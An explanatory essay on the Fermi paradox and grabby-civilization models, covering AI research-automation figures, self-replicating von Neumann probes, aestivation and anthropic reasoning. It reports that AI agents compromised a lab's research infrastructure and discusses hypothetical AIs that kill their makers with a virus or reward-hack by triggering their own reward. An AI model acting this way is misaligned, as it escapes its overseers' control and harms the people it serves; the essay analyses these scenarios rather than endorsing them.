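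A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees. On paid work outside research, scores are still low but rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test began, and Claude Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's tests, scored 15.8%.

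AI research is the work closest to designing minds, and in November OpenAI published measurements of how much of its own research it can hand to AI agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but had a 75% failure rate on complex code for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

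People still provide most of the direction for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. By November this was starting to change. Researchers told OpenAI that humans had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

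AI is also speeding up the development of AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers' work must have become. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence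 within a year.

These results make it very unlikely that designing minds is a hard step. If the step took 50 Gyr on average, its chance of happening in any given century would be 2 in a billion. If it depended on one improbable breakthrough, we would also expect a long period of failure followed by sudden success, but the models have improved at many kinds of task within months. They could still lack something, most plausibly the judgement that open-ended research requires. But this would add to the exponent only if it took billions of years on average to find, and the tests give no evidence of a delay that long.

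### Machines that keep themselves going

All of these tests cover work that people do at a computer. Some of the freelance projects involve architecture, but the agent delivers plans rather than a building. The results therefore leave open the second half of the bootstrapping claim, that machines could eventually run the industry they depend on without people.

Bacteria prove that matter can gather energy and materials and copy itself without help. Like Moravec's birds, they are proof that something is possible, and they would be even if life had arisen on only one planet in the universe. The human economy is a closer comparison for machines, because bacteria are not built like computers and their parts don't come from factories. The economy already replaces its own mines, power stations and factories, but people do some of the work. Machines would have to take over the people's share, including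 the parts that are hardest to automate.

OpenAI expects the least automatable parts of research to fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck as agents take over the easier tasks. A similar bottleneck in industry could make the step from brains to machines take centuries or longer instead of decades. Even if it took 100,000 years, that would be a fixed delay too short to affect when grabby civilizations appear.

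The larger risk is that a civilization fails while its machines still depend on people, because a disaster that killed the people would then stop the machines too. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. In the summer of 2026 it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. That pause was a small delay, but if a fatal mistake at this stage would leave a civilization no second chance, the step from brains to machines would be a try-once step.

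### What Earth's speed says about other planets

If machines on Earth become self-sustaining within a few centuries, that will be much better evidence about other planets than the evolution of humans is, because people exist whether or not machines ever succeed them. People alive now are watching a planet before they know the outcome, which is the position Whitmire wrongly assumed for the origin of life.

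One success would be surprisingly informative. Suppose the share of civilizations at our stage that make the change as quickly as we do is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in ten billion and one. A success here would then make it about 90% likely that the share is at least a tenth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started from similar assumptions but could not tell a hard step from an almost impossible one, because they could observe only successes. Machines looking back a million years from now would face the same problem if they counted only other machines as observers like themselves.

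Building machine intelligence on Earth would not show how many planets reach our stage, since the selection effect still applies to the earlier steps. It would also be weak evidence about species very different from us. A species living underwater might never build a computer, and one without competing countries and companies might take a thousand times as long.

Such a delay would hardly change when civilizations begin to expand, but like a temporary ban on intelligent machines, it would raise the share of civilizations that are still organic.

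## How machine intelligence could spread, and why the sky looks empty

Machines that could run their own mines, power stations and factories would not have to stay on the planet where their makers evolved. Asteroids have metal and sunlight but no air or food, which matters much more to an animal than to a machine. Machines would have an even greater advantage in travelling between stars.

### Why machines travel better than organisms

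At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship takes more than 40 years to reach the nearest star and 1,000 years to go 100 light-years. A living crew would need air, food, medicine, heavy shielding and a society stable enough to raise many generations on board. Machines could shut down for the journey. Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, adds that a civilization could launch machines in large numbers and accept that many would fail, while few would accept such losses among settlers.

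Weight also counts against a crew, because a fast ship needs a lot of fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that a fixed launcher at home, such as a long electromagnetic gun, brings the ship up to speed, so the ship carries only the fuel for braking. Its mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards is

e^(artanh(*v*/*c*) / *u*)

where *v* is the cruising speed, *c* is the speed of light and *u* is the speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of *c*. (The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, allows for relativity. At low speeds it is almost equal to *v*/*c*.) For a rocket powered by nuclear fission, *u* is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, such a ship must start out about a million times as heavy as its payload.

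A 30-gram machine would therefore need a 31-tonne rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a ship with human couples, life support and a factory to weigh thousands of tonnes, and each thousand tonnes would need a rocket of about a billion tonnes. These figures assume that the rocket uses 90% of the energy in its fuel, which they call perhaps their least conservative assumption. At half that efficiency, the starting mass would be about 300 times larger.

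Ivliev imagines that machines could still spread biological life by carrying frozen embryos, or just the genetic instructions for making them, and growing organisms at their destination.

### Probes that build more probes

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and nobody could afford to build a separate probe for each. A self-reproducing probe, often called a *von Neumann probe* after the mathematician John von Neumann, avoids the problem by making more probes from what it finds. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, traces the proposal back to 1980, when Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler both published versions of it. A probe would work like this:

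1. It slows down near a star and lands on an asteroid or a small moon.
2. It sets up a power supply and begins to mine.
3. It builds a factory, and the factory builds copies of the probe.
4. The copies leave for other stars and do the same there.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that a civilization using self-replicating probes has to build only the first generation. Freitas's design weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit and guess that an advanced version could weigh 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. An acorn grows with the help of soil, water and air, so the comparison makes a tiny probe conceivable but doesn't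 show that one could copy itself using only the materials in an asteroid.

If every probe made one copy every 500 years, 38 doublings would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars. That takes 19,000 years, so the supply of probes is not a serious constraint. The time to cover the galaxy depends on how fast the probes travel and how often they stop. The table gives the time to cross 100,000 light-years and compares it with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. In the cases with stops, the probes stop every 10 light-years.

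| Journey | Time | Share of the galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the speed of light, no stops | 1 million years | 0.01% |
| A tenth of the speed of light, 500-year stops | 6 million years | 0.06% |
| A hundredth of the speed of light, 500-year stops | 15 million years | 0.15% |
| A tenth of the speed of light, 10,000-year stops | 101 million years | 1% |

The crossing would take as long as the galaxy has existed only if the stops averaged about a million years each. Probes that copy themselves could explore the galaxy much faster than probes that don't. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, a simulation study from 2009, found that four probes that don't reproduce would need about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy.

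Hart's 1975 argument was about migrating people. Tipler replaced them with machines, which made the argument harder to escape, because a species that hates long journeys could still send probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), he thought probes were so economical that any advanced civilization would use them, and estimated that colonizing the galaxy this way would take about 200 million years. Since nobody has found such a probe, he concluded that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy.

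Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that any intelligent species would refuse to build self-replicating probes and would destroy those that others built, because a single probe that kept multiplying could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. Their argument requires every civilization to be equally careful, or the careful ones to have guards almost everywhere. Guards spread throughout the galaxy would themselves be the kind of expansion that Tipler expected us to see. A designer could also limit the number of copies. In Ivliev's version, each probe makes two or three, and the civilization that launched them can shut them down.

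*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) agrees with Tipler. It suggests that the first species to travel between stars destroys all the others without noticing them, as builders destroy an anthill.

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) raises two objections to the spread of self-replicating probes. The first is that copying errors build up until the probes no longer work. This is a real problem for probes that hop from star to star, since crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, but it matters much less if each probe travels a long way before it reproduces. The second is that nobody who lives for a few thousand years would pay for a project that takes millions. That may be true of organisms, but machines that expected to last for millions of years would have a reason to wait for the results.

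### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization able to settle its own galaxy could settle others with little extra effort. Space between galaxies is emptier than space between stars, so a dormant probe that can survive a thousand years of travel might survive a billion. They propose sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy instead of moving outwards step by step.

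The energy would come from taking Mercury apart. Solar panels on the planet would power the first mining, and the mined material would be made into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and power more mining. Because the mining would keep speeding up, the planet would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors would then power the launchers. The table shows Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations for a 30-gram machine with three kinds of braking rocket. The launch time assumes that all the collected energy goes into launching.

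| Speed (share of the speed of light) | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With Freitas's 500-tonne machine, the launch would take between about 900 and 11,000 years, which is still short on a galactic timescale. None of this technology exists. Armstrong and Sandberg claim only that known physics allows it, and that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, such as building an oak from an acorn.

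The same calculation run backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us. Probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light would have arrived by now from any of 2.6 million galaxies. If one galaxy in a million had sent them, the chance that none had reached the Milky Way would be about 8%.

If machines that conquered the Earth would have stopped humans from evolving, we could only find ourselves on a planet they had not conquered. The absence of conquerors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that launches of interstellar probes are very rare. Probes that left the Earth alone would not have stopped humans from evolving, so a careful search that found no old machines in the Solar System would be better evidence.

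### What machines change in the grabby model

The grabby model applies to any kind of expander, but machine intelligence would affect two of its quantities, the expansion speed and the transition ratio *R*.

Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Hopping between neighbouring stars would be far too slow, because with 500-year stops every 10 light-years, even a ship moving at the speed of light would average less than 2% of it. A probe cruising at 90% of the speed of light would have to cover at least 560 light-years between such stops to average half the speed of light. The long jumps that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would do this easily, because a 500-year stop hardly matters on a journey of millions of years. But only travellers that can shut down for millions of years could make these jumps. So if Hanson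 and colleagues are right about the speed, the expanders are almost certainly machines, or life that machines carry in a dormant state.

Machine intelligence could raise or lower *R*. If machines make expansion easy, more civilizations should manage it and *R* should be small. If AI tends to destroy its makers, prefers to stay at home, or spreads without leaving visible traces, *R* could be enormous.

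### The ratio *R*

In the model, every grabby civilization begins as a quiet one, and one in *R* quiet civilizations soon becomes grabby. Hanson and colleagues estimate how many grabby civilizations there are, so each guess about *R* gives an expected number of quiet ones. If humanity is typical, its chance of becoming grabby is 1 in *R*.

With *n* = 6, *R* must be more than about 10,000 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. In a rough calculation, grabby civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light might each end up with about 10 million average galaxies, which contain as many stars as 10,000 Milky Ways. That is one grabby civilization for every 10,000 galaxies like ours, so quiet civilizations must be 10,000 times as common for each such galaxy to have one on average.

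For a quiet civilization to be active in our galaxy now, *R* must be more than about 10 million. Hanson and colleagues assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. If the number of civilizations grows as time to the sixth power, only about one in 2,300 of those that have ever existed began in the last million years.

Even if we include the whole universe, *R* must be more than about a thousand for us to expect one quiet civilization active on our *past light cone*. This is all the places and times from which light would be arriving here now. Such a civilization might have died out long ago, but the light it gave off while active would be reaching us today.

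Slower expansion lowers all three thresholds, because grabby civilizations are then closer together and more numerous. Shorter lifetimes raise the two thresholds that concern active civilizations. The table uses Hanson and colleagues' scaling rules.

| To expect one quiet civilization | Expansion near light speed, lifetime 1 million years | Half light speed, lifetime 1 million years | Half light speed, lifetime 10,000 years |
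|---|---|---|---|
| Active on our past light cone | 1,000 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Ever in our galaxy | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 2.5 million | 250 million |

If grabby civilizations are rarer than Hanson and colleagues estimate, *R*, the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones, would have to be higher to give the same number of quiet ones.

Astronomers who expect many civilizations usually assume, implicitly, a far larger *R*. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) considers a galaxy where a million planets each produce one technological civilization over 5 billion years. A new one appears every 5,000 years on average, so if civilizations last longer than that, more than one will usually exist at a time. Short lifetimes would explain why we have met nobody. But if there is one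 grabby civilization per 10,000 galaxies like ours, and each of these galaxies produces a million quiet ones, *R* is about 10 billion, and hardly any civilization can ever become grabby, whatever the average lifetime.

Radio silence is much weaker evidence about *R*. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* estimates the chance that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years since people became able to receive one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%, even with plenty of habitable planets. It was below 6% when life on other planets was assumed to take about as long to develop technology as it did here. If the chance of contact were 6%, we would hear nothing 94% of the time, so silence is barely evidence against that scenario.

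### Hope for humanity and hope for signals

People who think humanity has a good chance of spreading to the stars must believe that *R*, the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones, is small. Robin Hanson, who co-wrote the grabby aliens paper, polled his Twitter followers, and their median answer was about 2.5. With an *R* of 2.5 and expansion near the speed of light, the expected number of other quiet civilizations that have ever lived in our galaxy is about 1 in 4,000, and the expected number active now is 1 in 4 million. Someone who hopes to pick up a signal from a living civilization in the galaxy has to suppose that *R* is in the millions, and that a typical civilization at our stage has almost no chance of becoming grabby. Finding such a signal would therefore be bad news for the same reason that Bostrom would regret finding fossils on Mars.

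A signal would be less discouraging if civilizations stay quiet by choice. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that extra resources bring a rich society less and less benefit, so even a highly advanced AI might have no reason to colonize a whole galaxy. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that we might not want our descendants to become grabby, though they think we would at least want the option. Choice is harder to accept as the explanation if *R* is large, because an *R* of 10 million means that 9,999,999 out of 10 million civilizations either choose to stay quiet or fail.

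Searches would also be more likely to succeed if signals outlast their senders. A beacon that ran for 100 million years after its builders died would lower the threshold for finding something active in the galaxy now from 10 million to about 100,000. Even longer-lasting beacons couldn't lower it below 10,000, because someone must have existed to build one.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would favour larger values of *R*, in proportion to their size, because more quiet civilizations means more observers like us. On that view, humanity's prospects are worse than the thresholds alone suggest, and searches are more likely to succeed.

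### AI that destroys its makers

Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that civilizations build superintelligent AI before they settle a second planet, and that the AI destroys them. AI weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Garrett argues that AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing power, while space travel is held back by energy, materials and the hazards of space. He expects civilizations to last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio.

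He then uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilizations appear by how long they last. With optimistic estimates of how often life and intelligence arise, a new civilization appears in the galaxy every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, so radio astronomers would have almost none to detect.

But an AI that killed its makers could still expand. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) takes this point from Hanson's remark about what might lie ahead of us: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". On Garrett's own figures, one civilization per century comes to 50 million over 5 billion years. If only one AI in a million outlived its makers and spread, about 50 waves of expansion would have crossed the galaxy.

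Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel, but he concludes that both the makers and their machines perish. A nuclear war could destroy both if the machines still depended on people, but a virus that killed only the makers would leave a self-sufficient AI intact. His argument therefore explains the empty sky only if nearly every civilization destroys itself in the short period when its machines are dangerous but not yet independent. It is hard to see why that would happen 50 million times without an exception.

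The empty sky is evidence against believing both that civilizations like ours are common and that AI usually replaces them and expands. It doesn't show that AI is safe. If hard steps make civilizations like ours extremely rare, their own AI could kill nine out of ten of them, and the machines could be spreading through galaxies too far away for us to see.

One objection from readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, another copy of the same post, was that expansion close to the speed of light would give almost no warning. Hanson and colleagues use this effect to estimate expansion speeds. Such fast expansion can reconcile common AI takeovers with an empty sky, but AI would then set a deadline for other civilizations to appear rather than being the Great Filter.

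The other objection was that an AI might not want more resources. For example, one that had learned to trigger its own reward signal might be content to stay where it was and keep doing that. Some AIs might well behave this way, but that would explain the empty sky only if all or nearly all of them did.

*The Great Filter hypothesis* concludes that machines never become conscious, since we would otherwise see them colonizing the universe. The inference fails because a probe could mine, build and navigate without being conscious. Bacteria have spread over the whole Earth, and no one supposes they had to be conscious to do it. The lack of colonizing machines could also mean that few civilizations ever built them.

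### Expansion that nobody would notice

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that AI is already widespread and that we haven't noticed. Such AI would spread much faster than organisms, use resources efficiently, send messages not meant for us, and operate so diffusely that it left no detectable footprint. It would have no reason to contact us, because we would be neither a threat nor a useful resource.

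Ivliev gives numbers for quiet expansion. He calls the decisive threshold *autonomous AI-cosmoindustry*, when a civilization's machines can maintain and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. Beyond that point, a civilization could send out a 10-kilogram probe at a hundredth of the speed of light, with a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours. That is about the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each probe made two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

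The probes would serve as insurance. Ivliev writes that sending them is rational if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a disaster that destroys a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost. Since *c* is tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough. He uses this against the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would give up on galactic expansion because the motives for it are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that AI might drop the prestige projects, but asks why it would refuse to make backups. His inequality leaves out the risk that copies of an AI around other stars could change and come back as rivals, which might worry a cautious civilization more than the energy needed to send the probes.

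Such backups would use little power, produce little waste heat and avoid planets with life. Astronomers have searched infrared data for galaxies in which a civilization has turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and they found no obvious cases. That is good evidence against conspicuous galaxy-scale industry, but these searches would miss what Ivliev describes. If he is right, we can't use the empty sky to infer that grabby civilizations move fast, and many of the quiet civilizations counted in *R* may be doing very well, so a large *R* would be no reason to fear for humanity.

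Quiet expansion alone doesn't explain why nobody has found a probe here, and Ivliev doesn't claim it does. He thinks old civilizations of this kind probably never arose anywhere from which they could have reached the Solar System, and he places the filter before the threshold. He recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small machine could last a long time. A thorough search that found no probes would count against quiet expansion, but nobody has done one.

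His account of why expansion would be quiet has a weakness. He rejects the idea that every civilization stays at home, because values differ and one exception is enough to fill the galaxy. By the same reasoning, one civilization that preferred to dismantle planets and enclose stars would make expansion visible. So if there are many expanders, quietness can't explain an empty sky, even if it hides most of them.

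### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that old civilizations have already expanded and are now dormant. They call this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. It suits machines especially well, because a civilization running as software could pause for a trillion years without experiencing the wait.

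A civilization might wait because computing takes less energy when the universe is colder. Computers have to erase information to correct errors and reuse memory, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so a joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and a joule will then be able to erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would power more computation then than the whole observable universe could power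 today.

Waiting explains the silence only if nearly every civilization does it and it is almost impossible to detect. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a waiting civilization could leave the stars shining, because a typical star radiates away less than a tenth of one percent of its mass over its life. It would have more reason to prevent black holes from forming, since they swallow about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars, and it might do this by seeding gas clouds with dust. Astronomers would then notice a shortage of the heaviest, bluest stars.

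The expansion of the universe is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. It is carrying most galaxies permanently out of reach, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization could increase the long-term mass of its own cluster by a few orders of magnitude if it moved matter inwards before that happened. A patient civilization therefore has a good reason to be active now, at least until it has collected what it wants, and this activity would be very visible. They also recognize that one impatient civilization would undermine the explanation. They suggest that we may live inside the territory of an old civilization that restrains the others, which requires it to control our region without having shown itself.

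The most damaging reply concerns the physics. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) points out that erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature determined the energy needed to erase each bit. But a civilization could put the disorder into anything that isn't yet in equilibrium.

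Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine can run on the heat that flows between them, use the work to erase bits, and pass the disorder to the cold rock until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how much more disorder the two rocks can absorb, not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilization can erase as many bits today as it could in a trillion years.

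The universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and other things far from equilibrium, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization gains nothing by waiting before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. After that, waiting would help, as Sandberg and colleagues said. Even then, as long as the civilization still had matter to build with, it could wall off some of the background radiation and put more disorder there. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model leaves out much of how the real universe expands, but their main point rests on ordinary thermodynamics.

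Their correction reverses the behaviour the hypothesis implies. If matter limits computing, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should take control of as much matter as it can, and has no reason to stop working while it does so.

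## Why we find ourselves biological

If machine civilizations spread through the universe, they will probably contain most of the minds that ever exist. A mind picked at random should then belong to one of them. But we are biological, and our species still lives on one planet.

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, the physicist Ken Olum estimated how odd it is that we live in a small civilization, without considering machines. He supposed that a civilization filling a galaxy like ours would have a billion planets with 10 billion people on each, or 10¹⁹ people. Even if only one civilization in ten has grown that large and the rest are like ours, one person in 100 million lives in a small civilization. A civilization that used most of its stars' light could have a billion times as many people around each star. That would be easier for machines, which don't need habitable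 planets.

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) raises an objection to the grabby aliens model. Hanson and colleagues use a deadline to explain why we don't live much later, around a small star. But the grabby civilizations that set the deadline would contain nearly all the observers in the universe, and we aren't among them, so we would still be atypical.

Anyone troubled that we don't live around a small star should, Barta thinks, be just as troubled that we aren't grabby aliens.

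### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

How strange our position is depends on whether we use the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption. Under self-sampling, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in some *reference class* who ever actually exist. Under self-indication, you first weight each theory in proportion to the number of observers it implies, then reason in the same way.

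In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) uses two possible futures to compare the rules. Suppose that 60 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will either die out after 200 billion people have lived or last long enough for 200 trillion. Most people in the larger future could be machines, as long as machines belong to the reference class. Suppose also that the two futures seem equally likely until you consider your place in the order of births.

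| | Small future (200 billion) | Vast future (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a random person is the 60-billionth | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Belief under self-sampling | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Belief under self-indication, before considering birth order | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Belief under self-indication, after considering birth order | 50% | 50% |

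Under self-sampling, your place in the order is 1,000 times as probable in the small future, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Someone who began 1% sure of the small future would end up 91% sure. This is the *Doomsday argument*, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie introduced. Under self-indication, the odds of the vast future first rise by a factor of 1,000 because it has 1,000 times as many people, then fall by the same factor because of your birth order. The two effects cancel whatever the numbers are.

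The argument changes if there are many other civilizations. When small and vast civilizations both exist, each has had a 60-billionth person, so you can't tell from your birth rank which kind you live in. Self-sampling then counts against theories in which vast civilizations are common, because people born as early as we were would be a tiny share of everyone.

To choose between the rules, Olum imagines an experimenter who tosses a coin. She fills ten numbered rooms with people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. If she picked people at random from a huge pool, she was 100 times as likely to pick you after tails. That balances the 1 in 100 chance of being put in one of the first ten rooms after tails, so heads and tails are equally likely. If she had promised to include you whichever way the coin landed, you learn nothing from being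 picked, and heads is 99% likely.

Self-indication treats existence like the random pick, and self-sampling treats it like the promise. Olum prefers the random pick because everybody who exists is in the same position. The experimenter can make her promise to at most ten people, so most of the people in the 1,000 rooms could not reason from it.

Self-sampling and self-indication both have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and humanity resolves to settle space if it does, which would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000. Under self-sampling, the chance of an explosion drops to about 0.9%, even though the plan has no effect on the star. Self-indication avoids this, but it leads to the reckless bets against overwhelming evidence that Shulman and Bostrom describe. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* concludes that anyone who rejects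 the Doomsday argument needs a better reason than self-indication.

One could also reject all reasoning of this kind. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* argues that its results depend on how many observers there are and how civilizations behave when they meet, which nobody can predict. This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but Olum thinks we would lose too much by giving up the reasoning altogether. In an infinite universe, some civilization has had bad luck in every experiment it ever ran. If we never assume that we are typical, a failed search for a particle can't count against the theory that the particle exists, because we might be that civilization.

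### Who belongs to the class

Under self-sampling, the simplest solution to the puzzle is to leave machine minds out of the reference class. Hanson and colleagues in effect do this by comparing humanity only with other civilizations at the same stage. Barta objects that this choice is arbitrary. If we can exclude grabby aliens because we know we aren't grabby, we can also exclude everyone who lives around small stars because we know we don't live there. Humanity would then be typical, and we would not need a deadline to explain why it appeared so early.

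Hanson and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their use of our date. They want to know when civilizations begin, and a member of a grabby civilization could ask when its own ancestors began and get a similar date. A sample of beginnings therefore suits their question. But even if their use of the date is sound, it doesn't explain why we are living at the beginning of a civilization.

Olum considers a more general version, in which we should expect to be a typical civilization rather than typical individuals. He rejects it with another thought experiment. If you join one of many groups, half with 10 people and half with 1,000, you should expect to be in a large group. Similarly, it isn't surprising that we live in a large galaxy, even though small ones are more numerous, because the large ones contain most of the stars.

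Perhaps only people at our stage wonder about the puzzle, because later civilizations solved it long ago. Olum replies that the same reasoning would undermine ordinary science. Civilizations that have found a particle no longer wonder whether it exists, so if we compared ourselves only with those still wondering, failing to find the particle would never be evidence against it.

The choice of reference class matters much less under self-indication. In another of Olum's examples, God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. Under self-sampling, one of the humans should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees count as observers, and 50% sure if they don't, even though she knows she isn't a chimpanzee. Under self-indication, she should be 50% sure either way. The same would be true if machines replaced the chimpanzees, because adding them doesn't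 change how many observers are in her position.

### Few minds, unconscious minds and simulated minds

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) keeps machines in the reference class and concludes that humanity will probably not build superintelligence. Animals pose a similar puzzle, since they greatly outnumber humans and yet we find ourselves human. Pereira's solution is to weight each observer by its amount of conscious experience, so that a human counts for much more than a mouse, and a superintelligence would count for much more than a human. Since we are human, he infers that superintelligent minds probably don't account for most conscious experience.

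Pereira gives a reason to expect an obstacle to building superintelligent machines, without identifying one. He also thinks the argument makes human-level AI less likely, but the progress of AI since 2017 is direct evidence against that. Anyone who still trusts the argument has to place the obstacle later, perhaps in a disaster before such machines become numerous.

Machine civilizations might instead contain very few minds. Industry could spread without any minds, or each planet might have just one. By Olum's figures, most observers would live in small civilizations only if a civilization that filled a galaxy had fewer than about 90 minds per planet. Barta finds it strange that such expansionist aliens would leave their territory nearly empty. Olum adds that some civilizations would probably colonize their galaxies without changing what an individual is, and even one in a billion doing so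 would be enough for the puzzle to remain.

Machines might also not be conscious, in which case there would be no machine observers. The grabby model would still hold, because unconscious machines could still take over planets and set a deadline. But this reasoning would prove too much. Suppose someone is sure that expanding machine civilizations exist in Olum's proportions and 90% sure that the machines are conscious. Under self-sampling, finding themselves human should reduce that 90% to about 1 in 11 million. Nobody should be that confident that machines aren't conscious without examining one.

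We could also be simulated people inside a machine civilization without knowing it. Cook uses Bostrom's estimate of how much computing a civilization could do if it controlled our local supercluster of galaxies. Using about one part in 10²⁰ of its resources for one second, such a civilization could simulate as many people as had lived before it expanded. If civilizations run such simulations, we are probably in one.

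But that doesn't fully solve the puzzle. Simulated humans could greatly outnumber the original ones and still be a tiny share of all minds, unless the simulators devoted much of their computing power to them. Pereira doubts that they would. Running a simulation doesn't add to a computer's capacity, and simulating a detailed world for people to live in uses computing power that could have supported other minds.

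### If expansion almost never happens

Our position would be ordinary if almost no civilization grew large. Olum calculates that this would require fewer than about one in a billion to do so, and he can't think of any one cause that would stop all the others. He finds a combination of causes more plausible, though still "somewhat of a stretch". For example, one civilization in ten might survive nuclear war, one in ten of those might survive nanotechnology, and so on through nine obstacles.

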